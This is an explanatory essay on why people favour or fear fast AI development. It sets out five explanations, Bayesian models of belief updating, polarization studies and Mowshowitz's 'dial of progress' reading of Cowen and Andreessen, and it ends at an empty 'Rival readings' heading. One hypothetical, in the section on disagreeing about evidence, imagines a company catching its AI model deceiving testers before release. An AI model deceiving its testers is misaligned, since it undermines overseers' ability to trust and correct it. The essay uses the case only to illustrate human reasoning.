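# Why people favour or fear rapid AI development: the competing explanations and the evidence for them

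## The two positions and five explanations for them

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) closely disagree about how fast to develop it. Some want companies and governments to build more capable systems as quickly as they can. Others want them to slow down, or to go ahead only once they can show that the systems are safe. A well-known clash came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months. Some of the most heartfelt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to reduce the harm AI does to society. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts their objection that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded damage the industry was already causing.

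The *pro-progress position* is the view that AI development should go ahead quickly and that restraint does more harm than it prevents. The *AI-caution position* is the view that governments or developers should slow AI development, restrict it or make it conditional on safety. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024) uses the nickname "accels" for people who want to speed up work on superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) and who deny or play down the chance that it ends in catastrophe. "Decels" think that chance is considerable and that stopping is the only remedy. Nielsen admits that these are coarse approximations, and the two positions defined here are broader. A person can hold the pro-progress position while taking catastrophe seriously, or the AI-caution position without expecting human extinction.

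### Four judgements inside each position

A person's view about the pace of AI development depends on at least four judgements: how soon powerful AI will come, how dangerous it will be, what a given policy would achieve, and how to weigh the gains against the losses. People who agree on one of these often disagree on another.

People who disagree about how fast AI will change the world can still agree on policy, as two groups that published rival forecasts in April 2025 did. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* puts the start of a loop in which AI improves itself two to ten years away. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual economic growth of the kind that earlier inventions brought. Later that year the two groups wrote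 a joint article for the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it they agreed that developers should be open about their systems, that independent auditors should examine those systems and that nobody should let AI control critical systems on its own.

Expecting danger from AI and having hope for it are also separate matters, and Nielsen does both. He thinks it likely that science will eventually discover what he calls recipes for ruin, meaning cheap and simple instructions that a small group could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity, and that superintelligence would speed up the discovery. An entirely obedient machine would not reassure him, because it would give the same power to whoever gave the orders. Yet he also imagines an end to hunger, needless illness and the decay of old age, and he calls himself an optimist. He wants to accelerate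 safety together with capability, including the kinds of safety that markets will not supply. His optimism does not imply that he opposes restraint.

Someone can fear AI and still oppose a particular policy. The September 2023 essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* notes that many researchers who warn of extinction carry on building AI, and takes this as a sign that a pause is unrealistic. It adds that rules that are expensive to follow would probably protect the leading companies from start-ups. It still favours more regulation, chiefly because of present-day discrimination, surveillance and badly paid labour. People can also weigh gains and losses differently. Two people could agree that a technology carries a one per cent chance of disaster and a good chance of curing cancer, and still disagree about whether to build it. Much depends on how heavily each counts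 the interests of people who are not yet born.

Bristow and colleagues conclude from empirical work that opinion on AI is too varied to divide into two sides, and they apply this conclusion to the dispute between accelerationists and the cautious. They also warn that pushing people into opposed camps makes it easier to stereotype them. The same variety makes the dispute hard to explain, because what explains a person's forecast may not explain her view of regulation.

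### Five explanations

Observers have explained these differences in five main ways. Four of the explanations (sincere disposition, motivated reasoning, group cues and information) explain what people believe, and the fifth, strategic framing, explains what they say. Most of the evidence about well-known figures consists of what they say, which may differ from what they believe. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast, makes no claim about speakers' motives because the reasoning a person expresses may not be the reasoning that produced the opinion. Explaining a speech as strategic therefore leaves the speaker's private belief unexplained.

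**Strategic framing** is choosing what to say in public for its effect on the audience, whether or not the speaker believes it. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. An AI researcher who worries about catastrophe might likewise talk only about new medicines because he expects public alarm to produce bad laws. A campaigner who worries more about job losses might talk about extinction because it makes headlines. Both can do this without lying, by leaving out their other concerns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has proposed a theory of this kind about some prominent advocates of rapid development.

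**Sincere disposition** is a temperament or starting assumption, honestly held and formed before the AI debate, that makes one side's case feel right. Nielsen's example is the programmer John Carmack, who refused to consider whether recipes for ruin exist. Nielsen allows that Carmack may have been reasoning towards a conclusion he wanted, but thinks he is too honest for that to be likely. Nielsen suspects instead that people acquire "bundles of intuition" over thousands of hours of expert training. Physicists and chemists gain a feeling for how much power is hidden in matter, though physicists tend to have poor intuitions about scarcity. Economists mostly don't gain that feeling for matter, which might be why many of them find talk of extinction unconvincing. This is one scientist's impression, without data, but it shows how two careful people could honestly disagree. Some philosophers go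 further and hold that the same evidence can permit more than one rational response. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) gives the example of two people who draw different theories from the same evidence because one values explanatory power and the other values simplicity.

**Motivated reasoning** is judging evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a contest for school musicians, the man in the next seat insists that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and he turns out to be Aksel's father. The father may be sincere, since psychologists have found that biases typically leave no trace in consciousness. The wish need not be about money. Nielsen describes science as a core part of his identity and his doubts about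 it as sometimes gut-wrenching, and a person in that situation has a strong reason to hope that the danger is small. Someone who has spent ten years warning of the danger has a reason to hope, uncomfortably, that it is real.

**Group cues** are signals from people's party, profession or friends about which view people like them hold. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose case Vavova discusses, chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later realized that philosophers of his generation who had trained at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between kinds of truth that those trained at Harvard tended to reject, although both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed him that he seemed to believe in the distinction *because* he had gone to Oxford. A young engineer who moves to San Francisco, or a student who joins an AI safety society, could make a similar discovery about their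 views on AI. Social pressure can also lead people to keep quiet about doubts they still have, but that is strategic framing, because their belief has not changed.

According to the **information account**, people differ because they have met different facts and arguments. If so, their views should move closer together once they share what they know. The subject itself makes sharing harder, because the most direct way to argue that superintelligence could cause extinction is to describe a detailed route to it, and Nielsen points out that most people who could do so are sensibly reluctant. Information is also sometimes hard to separate from disposition. An engineer can pass on a fact about a virus in a minute, but Nielsen thinks he would have to convey "an entire culture" to get across his own sense of the danger.

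### Material interest and selection

*Material interest* means money, career or power that depends on which view prevails. It affects what people say through either strategic framing or motivated reasoning, though commentators on AI often treat it as an explanation in its own right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, observes that an interest can lead an expert to lie, and can also distort the opinion of a sincere expert. Suppose the head of a large AI company calls for strict licensing. She may talk about safety in order to get licences that she knows would keep out smaller rivals, which is strategic framing. Or she may have found the safety argument easier to accept because it suits her company, which is motivated reasoning. She could use the same words in both cases. The same ambiguity arises when an investor in start-ups praises acceleration.

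A study of published research on new cancer drugs, reported by Goldman, gives some idea of how large such effects can be. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. We cannot tell from this gap alone whether the companies' researchers slanted their reports, whether they honestly interpreted doubtful results favourably, or whether the companies had paid for studies of drugs that already looked promising.

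That last possibility is an instance of *selection*, which in the AI debate means that people's views decide which jobs and groups they join. Jobs and views are then correlated even though the jobs did not cause the views. For example, a hundred computer science graduates might include fifty who are hopeful about AI and fifty who are worried. If thirty of the hopeful and ten of the worried take jobs at AI companies, three quarters of the companies' new staff will be hopeful, compared with a third of the graduates who went elsewhere, though nobody has changed their mind. An outsider who surveyed both groups might conclude that salaries had influenced the employees' views.

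Selection can also look like strategic framing. A company that wants the public to hear good news can pick a spokesman who already believes it, and he will sincerely say what the company wants. Ballantyne notes the parallel in court, where a lawyer finds experts who favour her side. A sensible juror may discount such an expert because of how the lawyer chose him, without thinking him biased. Separating selection from the effects of interest requires knowing what people thought before they took the job and whether their views changed afterwards.

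### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

None of the five explanations can show by itself that a belief is false. Rejecting a claim because of where the belief in it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*, a name some logic textbooks also apply to accepting a claim because of its origin. Klement writes that whether the cat is on the mat depends on the cat and the mat, whatever caused someone to think so. In his example of a politician who takes a position on guns to win votes, her policy may still be right. If she had lost campaign money by taking that position, we might admire her courage, but that would not make her right either.

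C. S. Lewis used the name *Bulverism* for explaining why someone is wrong before showing that he is, a habit that often goes with the fallacy. In an essay of the 1940s he traced it to an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at five heard his mother answer his father's correct point about triangles by saying that he only made it because he was a man. Lewis's example is a bank balance. If I believe that I have plenty of money in my account, you can find out whether this is wishful thinking only by doing the sum. If the sum shows that I am wrong, my psychology may help to explain the mistake. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes his summary of the Bulverist's aim, which is to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons" while we have reasons and not causes.

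*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* divides participants in the AI debate into doomsayers, reformers and warriors, and proposes to decode the motives behind each group's language. It describes the doomsayers as deeply invested in the power of their own creations. The warriors stress competition with China, and the essay says some of them are moved simply by money. It sides with the reformers, whom it describes as "often motivated by insight". This comes very close to explaining opponents' views by their motives while crediting allies with good reasons. The essay is not pure Bulverism, though, because it also makes arguments about AI itself. For example, it includes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's claim that existential dangers will not be sudden and will leave time to change course, which readers can test without knowing anyone's motives.

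### What the origin of a belief can show

The origins of a claim can matter to someone who has to rely on another person's word, even if they do not settle whether the claim is true. Most people cannot check a technical argument about AI for themselves. Goldman calls this the situation of a novice facing two experts, and lists five things the novice can judge them by: how the experts argue against each other, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified judges think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their past record. If two experts are equally qualified but only one has a clear reason to distort the truth, it is reasonable to trust the other more.

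In such a case, the novice loses a piece of support for the belief. Klement compares wishful thinking to a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. The toy is unreliable, but it is right about half the time, so learning that a belief came from it gives no reason to think the belief false. That would require a source that is wrong more often than right, and few sources are that bad. But many arguments in the AI debate start from the fact that someone believes something. A common one is that leading researchers are frightened, that the best explanation is that they have seen real danger, and that the danger is therefore probably real. Klement's analysis implies that it is fair to answer this argument with a better explanation of the fear. If the answer succeeds, it defeats that argument for the danger but doesn't affect any others.

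Group cues matter most when one is counting heads. Goldman shows why with the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an expert, X, is three times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. Her belief then has a likelihood ratio of 3. A second expert, Y, now agrees with her. His agreement adds something only if

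If X believes a claim, Y is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

If Y follows X 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the ratio for the pair is 3 × (0.8 ÷ 0.8), which is still 3. If Y checks X's reasoning, and so agrees with her 80% of the time when the claim is true but only 40% of the time when it is false, the ratio doubles to 6. A thousand signatures on an open letter for or against an AI pause could therefore be much stronger evidence than one signature, or hardly stronger, depending on how the signatories came to their views.

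Discounting someone's view for bias takes more care than people usually give it. Ballantyne sets three conditions: the factor tends to bias judgements on the subject, it applies to this person, and nothing we know of counteracts it. Aksel's father might not meet the third if, for example, he were a professional contest judge trained to set aside such partiality. People also see bias far more readily in others than in themselves, and disagreement alone can prompt them to look for it. In one experiment that Ballantyne cites, American and Canadian students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq attributed more self-interest to him than supporters of the decision did. Ballantyne compares anyone who feels sure of being unbiased to a pilot at high altitude, where thin air can impair her judgement without her noticing. She can't tell whether she is short of oxygen by asking herself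 if her thinking seems clear, so she needs an instrument that the altitude doesn't affect.

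## What each explanation predicts when new evidence arrives

Observers can rarely see why a person holds a belief, but they can sometimes see how it changes. The five explanations predict different changes when someone meets new facts, speaks to a new audience, takes a new job or watches friends change their minds. Checking a real person against those predictions requires a standard for how a perfectly fair reasoner would respond to evidence. Bayes' rule provides one:

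new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 25% equals odds of 1:3. The old odds express a person's *prior*, the probability she gives the claim before seeing a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the one Goldman used for counting experts.

### How the same evidence can widen a gap

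Suppose an experiment produces a result that is three times as probable if advanced AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Anyone who accepts that ratio should multiply their odds of catastrophe by three. A sceptic who starts at 0.1%, or odds of 1:999, moves to 3:999, which is about 0.3%. A worried person who starts at 25%, or odds of 1:3, moves to 3:3, which is 50%. The gap between them doubles, from about 25 percentage points to about 50, even though they agree on the strength of the evidence and both updated correctly. Their failure to converge therefore doesn't prove that the sceptic ignored the result or that either of them is arguing in bad faith.

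Enough evidence would bring the sceptic and the worried person close to agreement. If more independent results of the same strength came in, the gap between them would keep growing until the fourth result, when the sceptic would be at 7.5% and the worried person at 96%. The gap would then shrink, and after the tenth both would be above 98%.

People who argue about AI seldom get ten independent results whose strength they agree on, so their priors continue to matter. Ben Garfinkel wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who are very worried about AI sometimes ask how the world would look different if AI wasn't going to kill everyone. The question seems to assume a high starting probability, perhaps near 50%, that evidence would have to lower. Garfinkel starts with a low probability and wants to hear arguments for raising it. He thinks it is very unclear how anyone should choose a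 prior for such a risk, so he isn't surprised that estimates vary hugely. In this model, a sincere disposition can simply be a prior that a person brought to the debate.

### Disagreeing about what the evidence means

People can also disagree about the likelihood ratio itself, and then the same evidence can push them in opposite directions. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) illustrates this with an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so they reach opposite conclusions about who is the stronger player without either making a mistake in reasoning.

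Something similar could easily happen with AI. Suppose Mira and Tom both put the probability of catastrophe at 25%, and then a company announces that it caught one of its models deceiving testers and corrected the fault before release. Mira takes this as a sign that safety checks are working, and thinks the news is half as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Her odds of catastrophe fall from 1:3 to 1:6, a probability of 14%. Tom thinks that for every fault the testers catch there are others they miss, and that the news is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming. His odds rise from 1:3 to 2:3, a probability of 40%.

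The psychologist Scott Plous found this pattern in a 1991 experiment on nuclear power. Supporters and opponents read identical descriptions of a real breakdown that the operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents more certain that it was not. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected breakdowns and judged a plant by whether it contained them, while opponents may have regarded any breakdown as dangerous. They argue that the result cannot show that anyone was irrational, though they do not claim to know what the participants were thinking.

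They also show that two people who agree entirely on how the evidence depends on the claim must change their beliefs in the same direction. To move apart, they need to differ about some further factor that affects the evidence, such as who is playing white. In one of their models, Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime, but she thinks that most experts disagree with her and that experts who are wrong tend to produce unreliable studies. Bob is only 20% confident, but he too thinks that most experts disagree with him and that experts who are wrong tend to produce unreliable studies. They then read two studies that contradict each other. Each has a reason to attribute the unwelcome study to the experts' bias, so under Bayes' rule Alice's confidence rises to about 88% and Bob's falls to about 12%. In simulations with a further factor of this kind and randomly chosen probabilities,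 the two people moved apart in between 5% and 12% of cases.

Real people follow the rule only roughly. Jern and colleagues asked 417 people to diagnose a fictional patient from two contradictory test results. For some participants, the diseases' known frequencies gave a good reason to dismiss one of the tests. When the researchers also reminded these participants that the tests could not both be right, 43% became more confident in their first diagnosis, compared with 22% of a control group. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less confident. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the task with 314 people in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*. The proportions shifted in the same way, but average confidence rose no more than in the control group. People diverged less than perfect reasoners would have. In a further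 study of 1,206 people, the researchers told some participants that one of the answers would mean higher taxes for them. Models without motivated reasoning still fitted the responses best, though an imaginary tax bill is a much weaker motive than a career.

### Drift that people can see coming

Jern and colleagues explain how two people's beliefs can move further apart after they see the same evidence, but the people in their models cannot tell beforehand which way they will move. Under the usual Bayesian assumptions, a person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. For example, Garfinkel suggests in his post that someone first hearing of a possible threat to human survival might reasonably give it a 10% probability and expect a 90% chance that a clearer understanding would be reassuring. If clarity would settle the matter completely, the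 average is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 100% = 10%, so she has no reason to be less worried today even though she expects to become less worried.

G. A. Cohen's case does not fit, because before he chose Oxford he could have predicted that he would come to accept the disputed distinction there, even though he had no opinion about it yet. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, points out that such predictions are common. Dorst had books by Steven Pinker and Thomas Piketty on his shelf, and knew that reading Pinker would make him more optimistic about the economic system and reading Piketty would make him less so. A graduate choosing between an AI company and an AI safety institute could make a similar prediction about her own views.

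Dorst largely accepts other writers' account of why beliefs drift so predictably, but rejects the conclusion most of them draw, that such beliefs must be irrational. He argues that some evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a reasonable person is unsure how to respond to it. His example is a word puzzle where you decide whether some letters with gaps between them can form a word. If you find the word, you know the answer. If you don't, you may just have missed it, so your confidence that there is one should fall only a little. Suppose that half of all such puzzles have a solution and you find half of the solutions. Your confidence will then rise from 50% to 100% on a quarter of the puzzles. If it falls to 45% on the rest, it will average about 59%. Each puzzle can be expected to make you more accurate, but a long run of them will leave you too confident that most have solutions.

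Dorst thinks arguments work the same way. A person who is hopeful about AI finds it easier to spot flaws in arguments that it is dangerous than in arguments that it isn't, because she knows where to look. If she finds a flaw, she has learned something definite, but if she doesn't, she can't be sure there isn't one. One objection is that someone who knows she will become more confident should correct for it now. Dorst replies that this assumes rational people can always tell whether they have responded rationally, when ambiguous evidence can leave them unsure. Philosophers can reasonably dispute that reply, but if it is right, predicting that a new employee will come to agree with her colleagues does not show that she has reasoned badly.

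### Motivated reasoning as a discount

Bayes' rule can represent motivated reasoning as a discount on unwelcome evidence. Suppose two people both put the probability that AI is dangerous at 10%, or odds of 1:9, and then read a result that favours danger with a likelihood ratio of 3. One applies the full ratio and reaches odds of 3:9, or 25%. The other hopes that the danger is small and, without noticing, raises the ratio to the power 0.2, which shrinks it to about 1.25, so he reaches only 12%.

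Nobody can tell from this one change that he is biased, because a third person who honestly considers the experiment weak, and gives it a ratio of 1.25, also ends at 12%. Their estimates differ when reassuring evidence of the same strength arrives. Starting again from 10%, the motivated reasoner applies it in full, dividing his odds by 3, and falls to 3.6%. The honest doubter thinks experiments of this kind are weak whichever way they turn out, so he divides by 1.25 and falls only to 8%.

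This comparison requires independent evidence that the two findings are equally strong. If the doubter sincerely believes that reassuring experiments are better designed than alarming ones, he will behave exactly like the motivated reasoner. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* proves more generally that, in a standard model of motivated reasoning, every biased person has an unbiased counterpart with different priors who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence. We therefore cannot tell which of two camps is biased just by watching how they respond to news about AI.

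Experimenters can get round the problem by controlling the strength of the evidence. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions on subjects such as crime and climate change. Participants answered each question with a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying which it was, from a source that either always told the truth or always lied, and judged which kind of source had sent it. Because they thought both directions equally likely, the message gave them no information about the source (a likelihood ratio of 1), and an unbiased reasoner would not have changed their view of it. Participants nonetheless thought messages favouring their party's view were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages against it. A replication a year later gave the same result. The method needs questions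 whose answers the experimenter already knows, so it could test people's reactions to facts about AI but not to the probability of catastrophe.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested for motivated reasoning by varying the order of information instead. A fair reasoner who learns two facts ends up with the same belief whichever comes first, but a motivated reasoner may not, because a fact that gives him something to hope for can change how he interprets the next one. They gave 1,500 Americans information about real ballot measures. Learning that politicians from their own party supported a measure raised participants' support by about 12 percentage points, more than twice the effect of reading a favourable reason. But the effect was no greater when participants learned of their party's support before reading the reason than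 after, so there was no sign that party loyalty had distorted how they interpreted the information. Thaler's topics were far more partisan than these measures, which may explain the different results.

In a second study, Little and Nunnari told another 1,500 people to argue for or against a measure. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour ended up about 7 points more supportive than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 points. Someone who joins a company's policy team or a campaign for a pause might be affected in the same way, because she then reads everything knowing which side she will have to defend. It is uncertain, though, whether a brief online exercise is a good guide to years in a job.

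### Predictions of the other explanations

Under **strategic framing**, a person's beliefs and public statements can change at different times. An executive who privately raises his estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 25% after an alarming experiment may give the same speech the next day, because his audience still rewards it. The speech changes when he addresses different people or when his incentives change, perhaps because a law he opposed has passed. The best evidence would be his private messages, or remarks he made to two audiences in the same week, when his beliefs had little time to change.

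The **group cues** explanation predicts that people change their views when their peers do, even without new facts. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* combines this explanation with motivated reasoning, proposing that a person's political leanings unconsciously determine how strongly she thinks new evidence supports or undermines a claim. Following one's peers can also be sensible, because their opinions may be evidence. Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, argues that polarisation within and between groups can occur without any individual being irrational. The clearest test of whether someone treats her peers' opinions as evidence is a case where they changed their views for a reason unconnected with the truth, such as a new party leader. If she does, and knows why they changed, she should keep her own view.

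If the **information account** is right, the least informed people will change their views most, and views will converge. Suppose Mira and Tom both start at a 10% probability of danger, and there are three independent arguments for danger, each of which triples the odds. Tom has heard all three, so his odds have risen from 1:9 to 3:1, or 75%. Mira has heard none and is still at 10%. After a long conversation, she should also be at 75%, and he should not have moved. If Mira had arguments that Tom had not heard, both would move, but they would still end in the same place. Two people who have shared everything they know and remain far apart must differ in some other way.

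If people's views come from **sincere disposition**, they may respond to new facts, but each person will start from their own prior and interpret the facts in their own way. There is no reason to expect their views to change with their audience, employer or friends. The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own, though several may apply to the same person.

| Explanation | New facts | New audience | New employer | Change among peers |
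|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic framing | Private belief moves; public statements stay the same while they still pay | Public statements change; private belief does not | Public statements change to suit the employer | Public statements change if peers can reward or punish the speaker |
| Sincere disposition | Belief moves according to the person's own prior and likelihood ratio; gaps may persist or widen | No change | No change | Little change |
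| Motivated reasoning | Belief moves fully on welcome facts and little on unwelcome ones | No change | Belief drifts towards what suits the employer | Little change, unless the person's wishes change too |
| Group cues | Little change until peers react | No change, unless the audience becomes the new peer group | Belief drifts towards colleagues' views | Belief follows |
| Information account | Belief moves, most among the least informed; views converge | No change | Belief changes only if the job brings new facts | Belief changes only if peers pass on new facts or arguments |

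The column for a new employer is the hardest to use because all three explanations predict the same change. An engineer who becomes more hopeful after joining an AI company may want her shares to rise, may be following her colleagues, or may have seen reassuring test results that outsiders haven't. It would help to know whether a colleague with the same shares who worked alone also became more hopeful, or whether she changed her mind again when the people around her did. She may also have been growing more hopeful before she applied, so the new job may not have caused the change.

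### Measuring how people update

Psychologists usually measure updating by asking people for an opinion, showing them some evidence and then asking again. A large recent example is *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025). Researchers who had published on different sides of the dispute over whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals jointly designed its two studies and preregistered their analysis plan. The studies had 6,181 American participants in total and tested three hypotheses: that conservatives update less, that ideology makes no difference, and that people at both extremes update less than moderates.

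The rival researchers considered 44 ways to measure rigidity and could agree on only one, how far people changed their beliefs in response to evidence. They used pairs of political statements. In one pair, the statements were that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. Each participant rated the accuracy of one statement from each pair on a scale of 0 to 100, read about supporting research from a university that left and right trusted about equally, and rated the statement again. The researchers measured updating as the change between the two ratings.

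Most people moved towards the evidence. In the first study, conservatives' ratings rose by an average of 17.7 points and liberals' by 20.4. In the second, the averages were 12.8 and 14.7. Across both studies, people who rated themselves one standard deviation more conservative moved at most about 1 point less on a scale from −100 to 100. People one standard deviation more extreme moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less. These effects are very small, and the researchers doubted that they mattered much in practice. They agreed on every number but accepted that some colleagues would see evidence that conservatives are more rigid, while others would see evidence that ideology makes no difference.

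Politics is therefore a very poor predictor of how readily someone will change her mind, and it would be rash to assume that either side of the AI debate is the closed-minded one. The study is a limited test of the five explanations because it measured changes in points, and Bayes' rule predicts different changes in points for people with different initial ratings. Someone who already rates a statement at 95 can barely raise her rating. The researchers also did not follow up to see whether the changes lasted.

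It is also unclear whether cognitive ability protects people from bias. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs after they received new information with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark, and found that more analytic thinkers came closer to it. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) found that people with higher cognitive ability were generally better at telling true news from false, but that ability increased motivated reasoning on some topics. More complex topics produced more motivated reasoning, which is a reason for caution about a subject as complicated as AI. Overconfident people also responded less to new information.

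## Tyler Cowen, Marc Andreessen and the "dial of progress" theory

Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University who writes for the blog Marginal Revolution. Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. In the first half of 2023, both men published arguments for pressing ahead with AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears that AI could cause human extinction, thought the arguments bizarrely poor, though he considered both men highly intelligent and well-meaning. His essay *The Dial of Progress* explains why such people would make such poor arguments by treating the arguments as strategic framing. Its readers soon proposed other explanations.

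### What Cowen argued

Cowen was a sceptic before the 2023 dispute. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) reproduces part of a talk he gave at the University of St Andrews in December 2022 about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He mentioned the worry that AI "may pulp us into paperclips", but his interest was in the historical and sociological question of how this worry had become entangled with campaigns against malaria.

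Cowen set out his case in a blog post of 27 March 2023, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, which The Free Press republished as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He writes that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", in a safe and dominant country where technology never changed radically, and that AI will end this calm. He compares AI to the printing press. Nobody who saw the first presses foresaw their effects, which included the scientific revolution and, much later, the circulation of books by Lenin and Hitler. He thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press.

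Cowen concludes that people should respond to detailed predictions about AI, including predictions of extinction, with "radical agnosticism", treating every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. He also warns that arguing about the future makes people gloomier, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a transformed society would hold together. He advises society to "take the plunge", but he also supports work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

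Two months later Cowen discussed the subject with the economist Russ Roberts. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he thinks people worried about AI risk need a more convincing case and are too willing to hand power to the state. Then the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many executives and engineers at leading AI companies signed it.

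Cowen responded in a June 2023 Bloomberg column, *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*. He says briefly that he does not think AI's current course poses an extinction risk, but almost everything else in the column is about politics. He argues that the word "extinction" will bring in national security officials, who will speed up American AI to keep it ahead. He also expects people to ask why the signatories don't simply stop building AI. The signatories come mostly from the West Coast, and he says a congressional aide would wonder why no community bankers or car dealers had signed. Because the column is openly about political effects and also states what Cowen believes about the risk, it doesn't show that he judges warnings by their political effects.

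### What Andreessen argued

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023. In it, he promises every child an infinitely patient AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator, then discusses five fears about AI.

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will kill everyone a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, that it has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. He also asks what evidence could prove the fear wrong. To the fear that AI will spread harmful speech, he replies that any system for restricting speech inevitably grows. He does not expect AI to destroy employment, because cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on other things, which creates new work. Nor does he expect it to worsen inequality, because the owners of a technology earn most by selling it to everybody.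 The only fear he accepts is that AI will help bad people do bad things, which he would counter with existing criminal law and the use of AI for defence. He thinks the greatest danger is that China will dominate AI, so he wants American companies to build as fast as they can. He also questions the motives of people who call for regulation, dividing them into sincere "Baptists" and self-interested "bootleggers".

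The writer Alan Jacobs annotated the essay page by page. He sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he still thought that Andreessen argued badly. Jacobs points out that Andreessen describes AI as "infinitely compassionate" in the early pages and as mere code that wants nothing in the later ones. He also complains that Andreessen answers the question of extinction only by calling the people who raise it a cult. That is a little unfair, because the toaster argument is also an answer, though a weak one. A chess program isn't alive either, and it still chooses moves that lead to checkmate. Andreessen has spent his career in software and must know this, and Mowshowitz wanted to explain why someone like him would make such an argument anyway.

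### The single dial

Mowshowitz's theory is that both men are speaking to a public that they believe cannot follow fine distinctions. Their reasoning, as he reconstructs it, has five steps:

1. Public debate can carry only a crude message for or against progress. In effect there is one dial, which sets how tightly society restricts what people do, in AI, energy, housing and everything else.
2. If the dial goes down, civilisation will eventually perish. If it goes up, people will prosper.
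3. Any public talk about the dangers of AI turns the dial down, whatever the speaker intended.
4. The ideal message would favour progress almost everywhere and make a narrow exception for extinction, but the exception would get lost. The resulting rules would protect established companies and hamper everyday uses of AI without preventing a catastrophe, and other technologies would suffer too.
5. A responsible person should therefore cheer for progress by whatever means work, and should judge an argument by its effect on the dial and not by its truth.

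People who reason this way could still work to prevent extinction, as long as they did it quietly among experts and officials. Mowshowitz suspects they fight so hard over AI because they are losing everywhere else and see AI as their last hope.

He accepts much of this. He thinks something like a single dial exists, and he would turn it up almost all the way. But he disagrees with the fifth step. He thinks only carefully designed measures could prevent extinction, and that people cannot design them while able thinkers are making arguments that aren't meant to be sound. He proposed a trade in which people worried about AI would campaign harder for progress in housing, energy and medicine. In return, people tired of the subject of extinction would decline to discuss it in public instead of dismissing it.

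One reader objected that governments had slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping technology in general. If the reader is right, the first step is false, but the theory requires only that Cowen and Andreessen believe that step.

There is good evidence that Cowen believed something close to this theory. In March 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, his colleague Robin Hanson proposed letting small groups volunteer to be infected under controlled conditions and then isolate. Cowen had described the light Dutch lockdown as "Hansonian", and Hanson protested that he had never argued for letting the virus spread freely. Cowen replied that politics filters every proposal, and that "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent". When Hanson asked whether merely permitting his scheme would lead governments to let the pandemic run wild, Cowen said yes.

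Cowen wrote this three years before the dispute over AI, so he did not invent the idea to win it. But the exchange supports only the first step. Cowen was telling Hanson frankly how the public would hear a proposal, and nothing suggests that he privately doubted what he said. The idea also led him to warn against loosening a restriction, whereas someone who always wanted the dial turned up would have welcomed Hanson's scheme.

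### Rival readings

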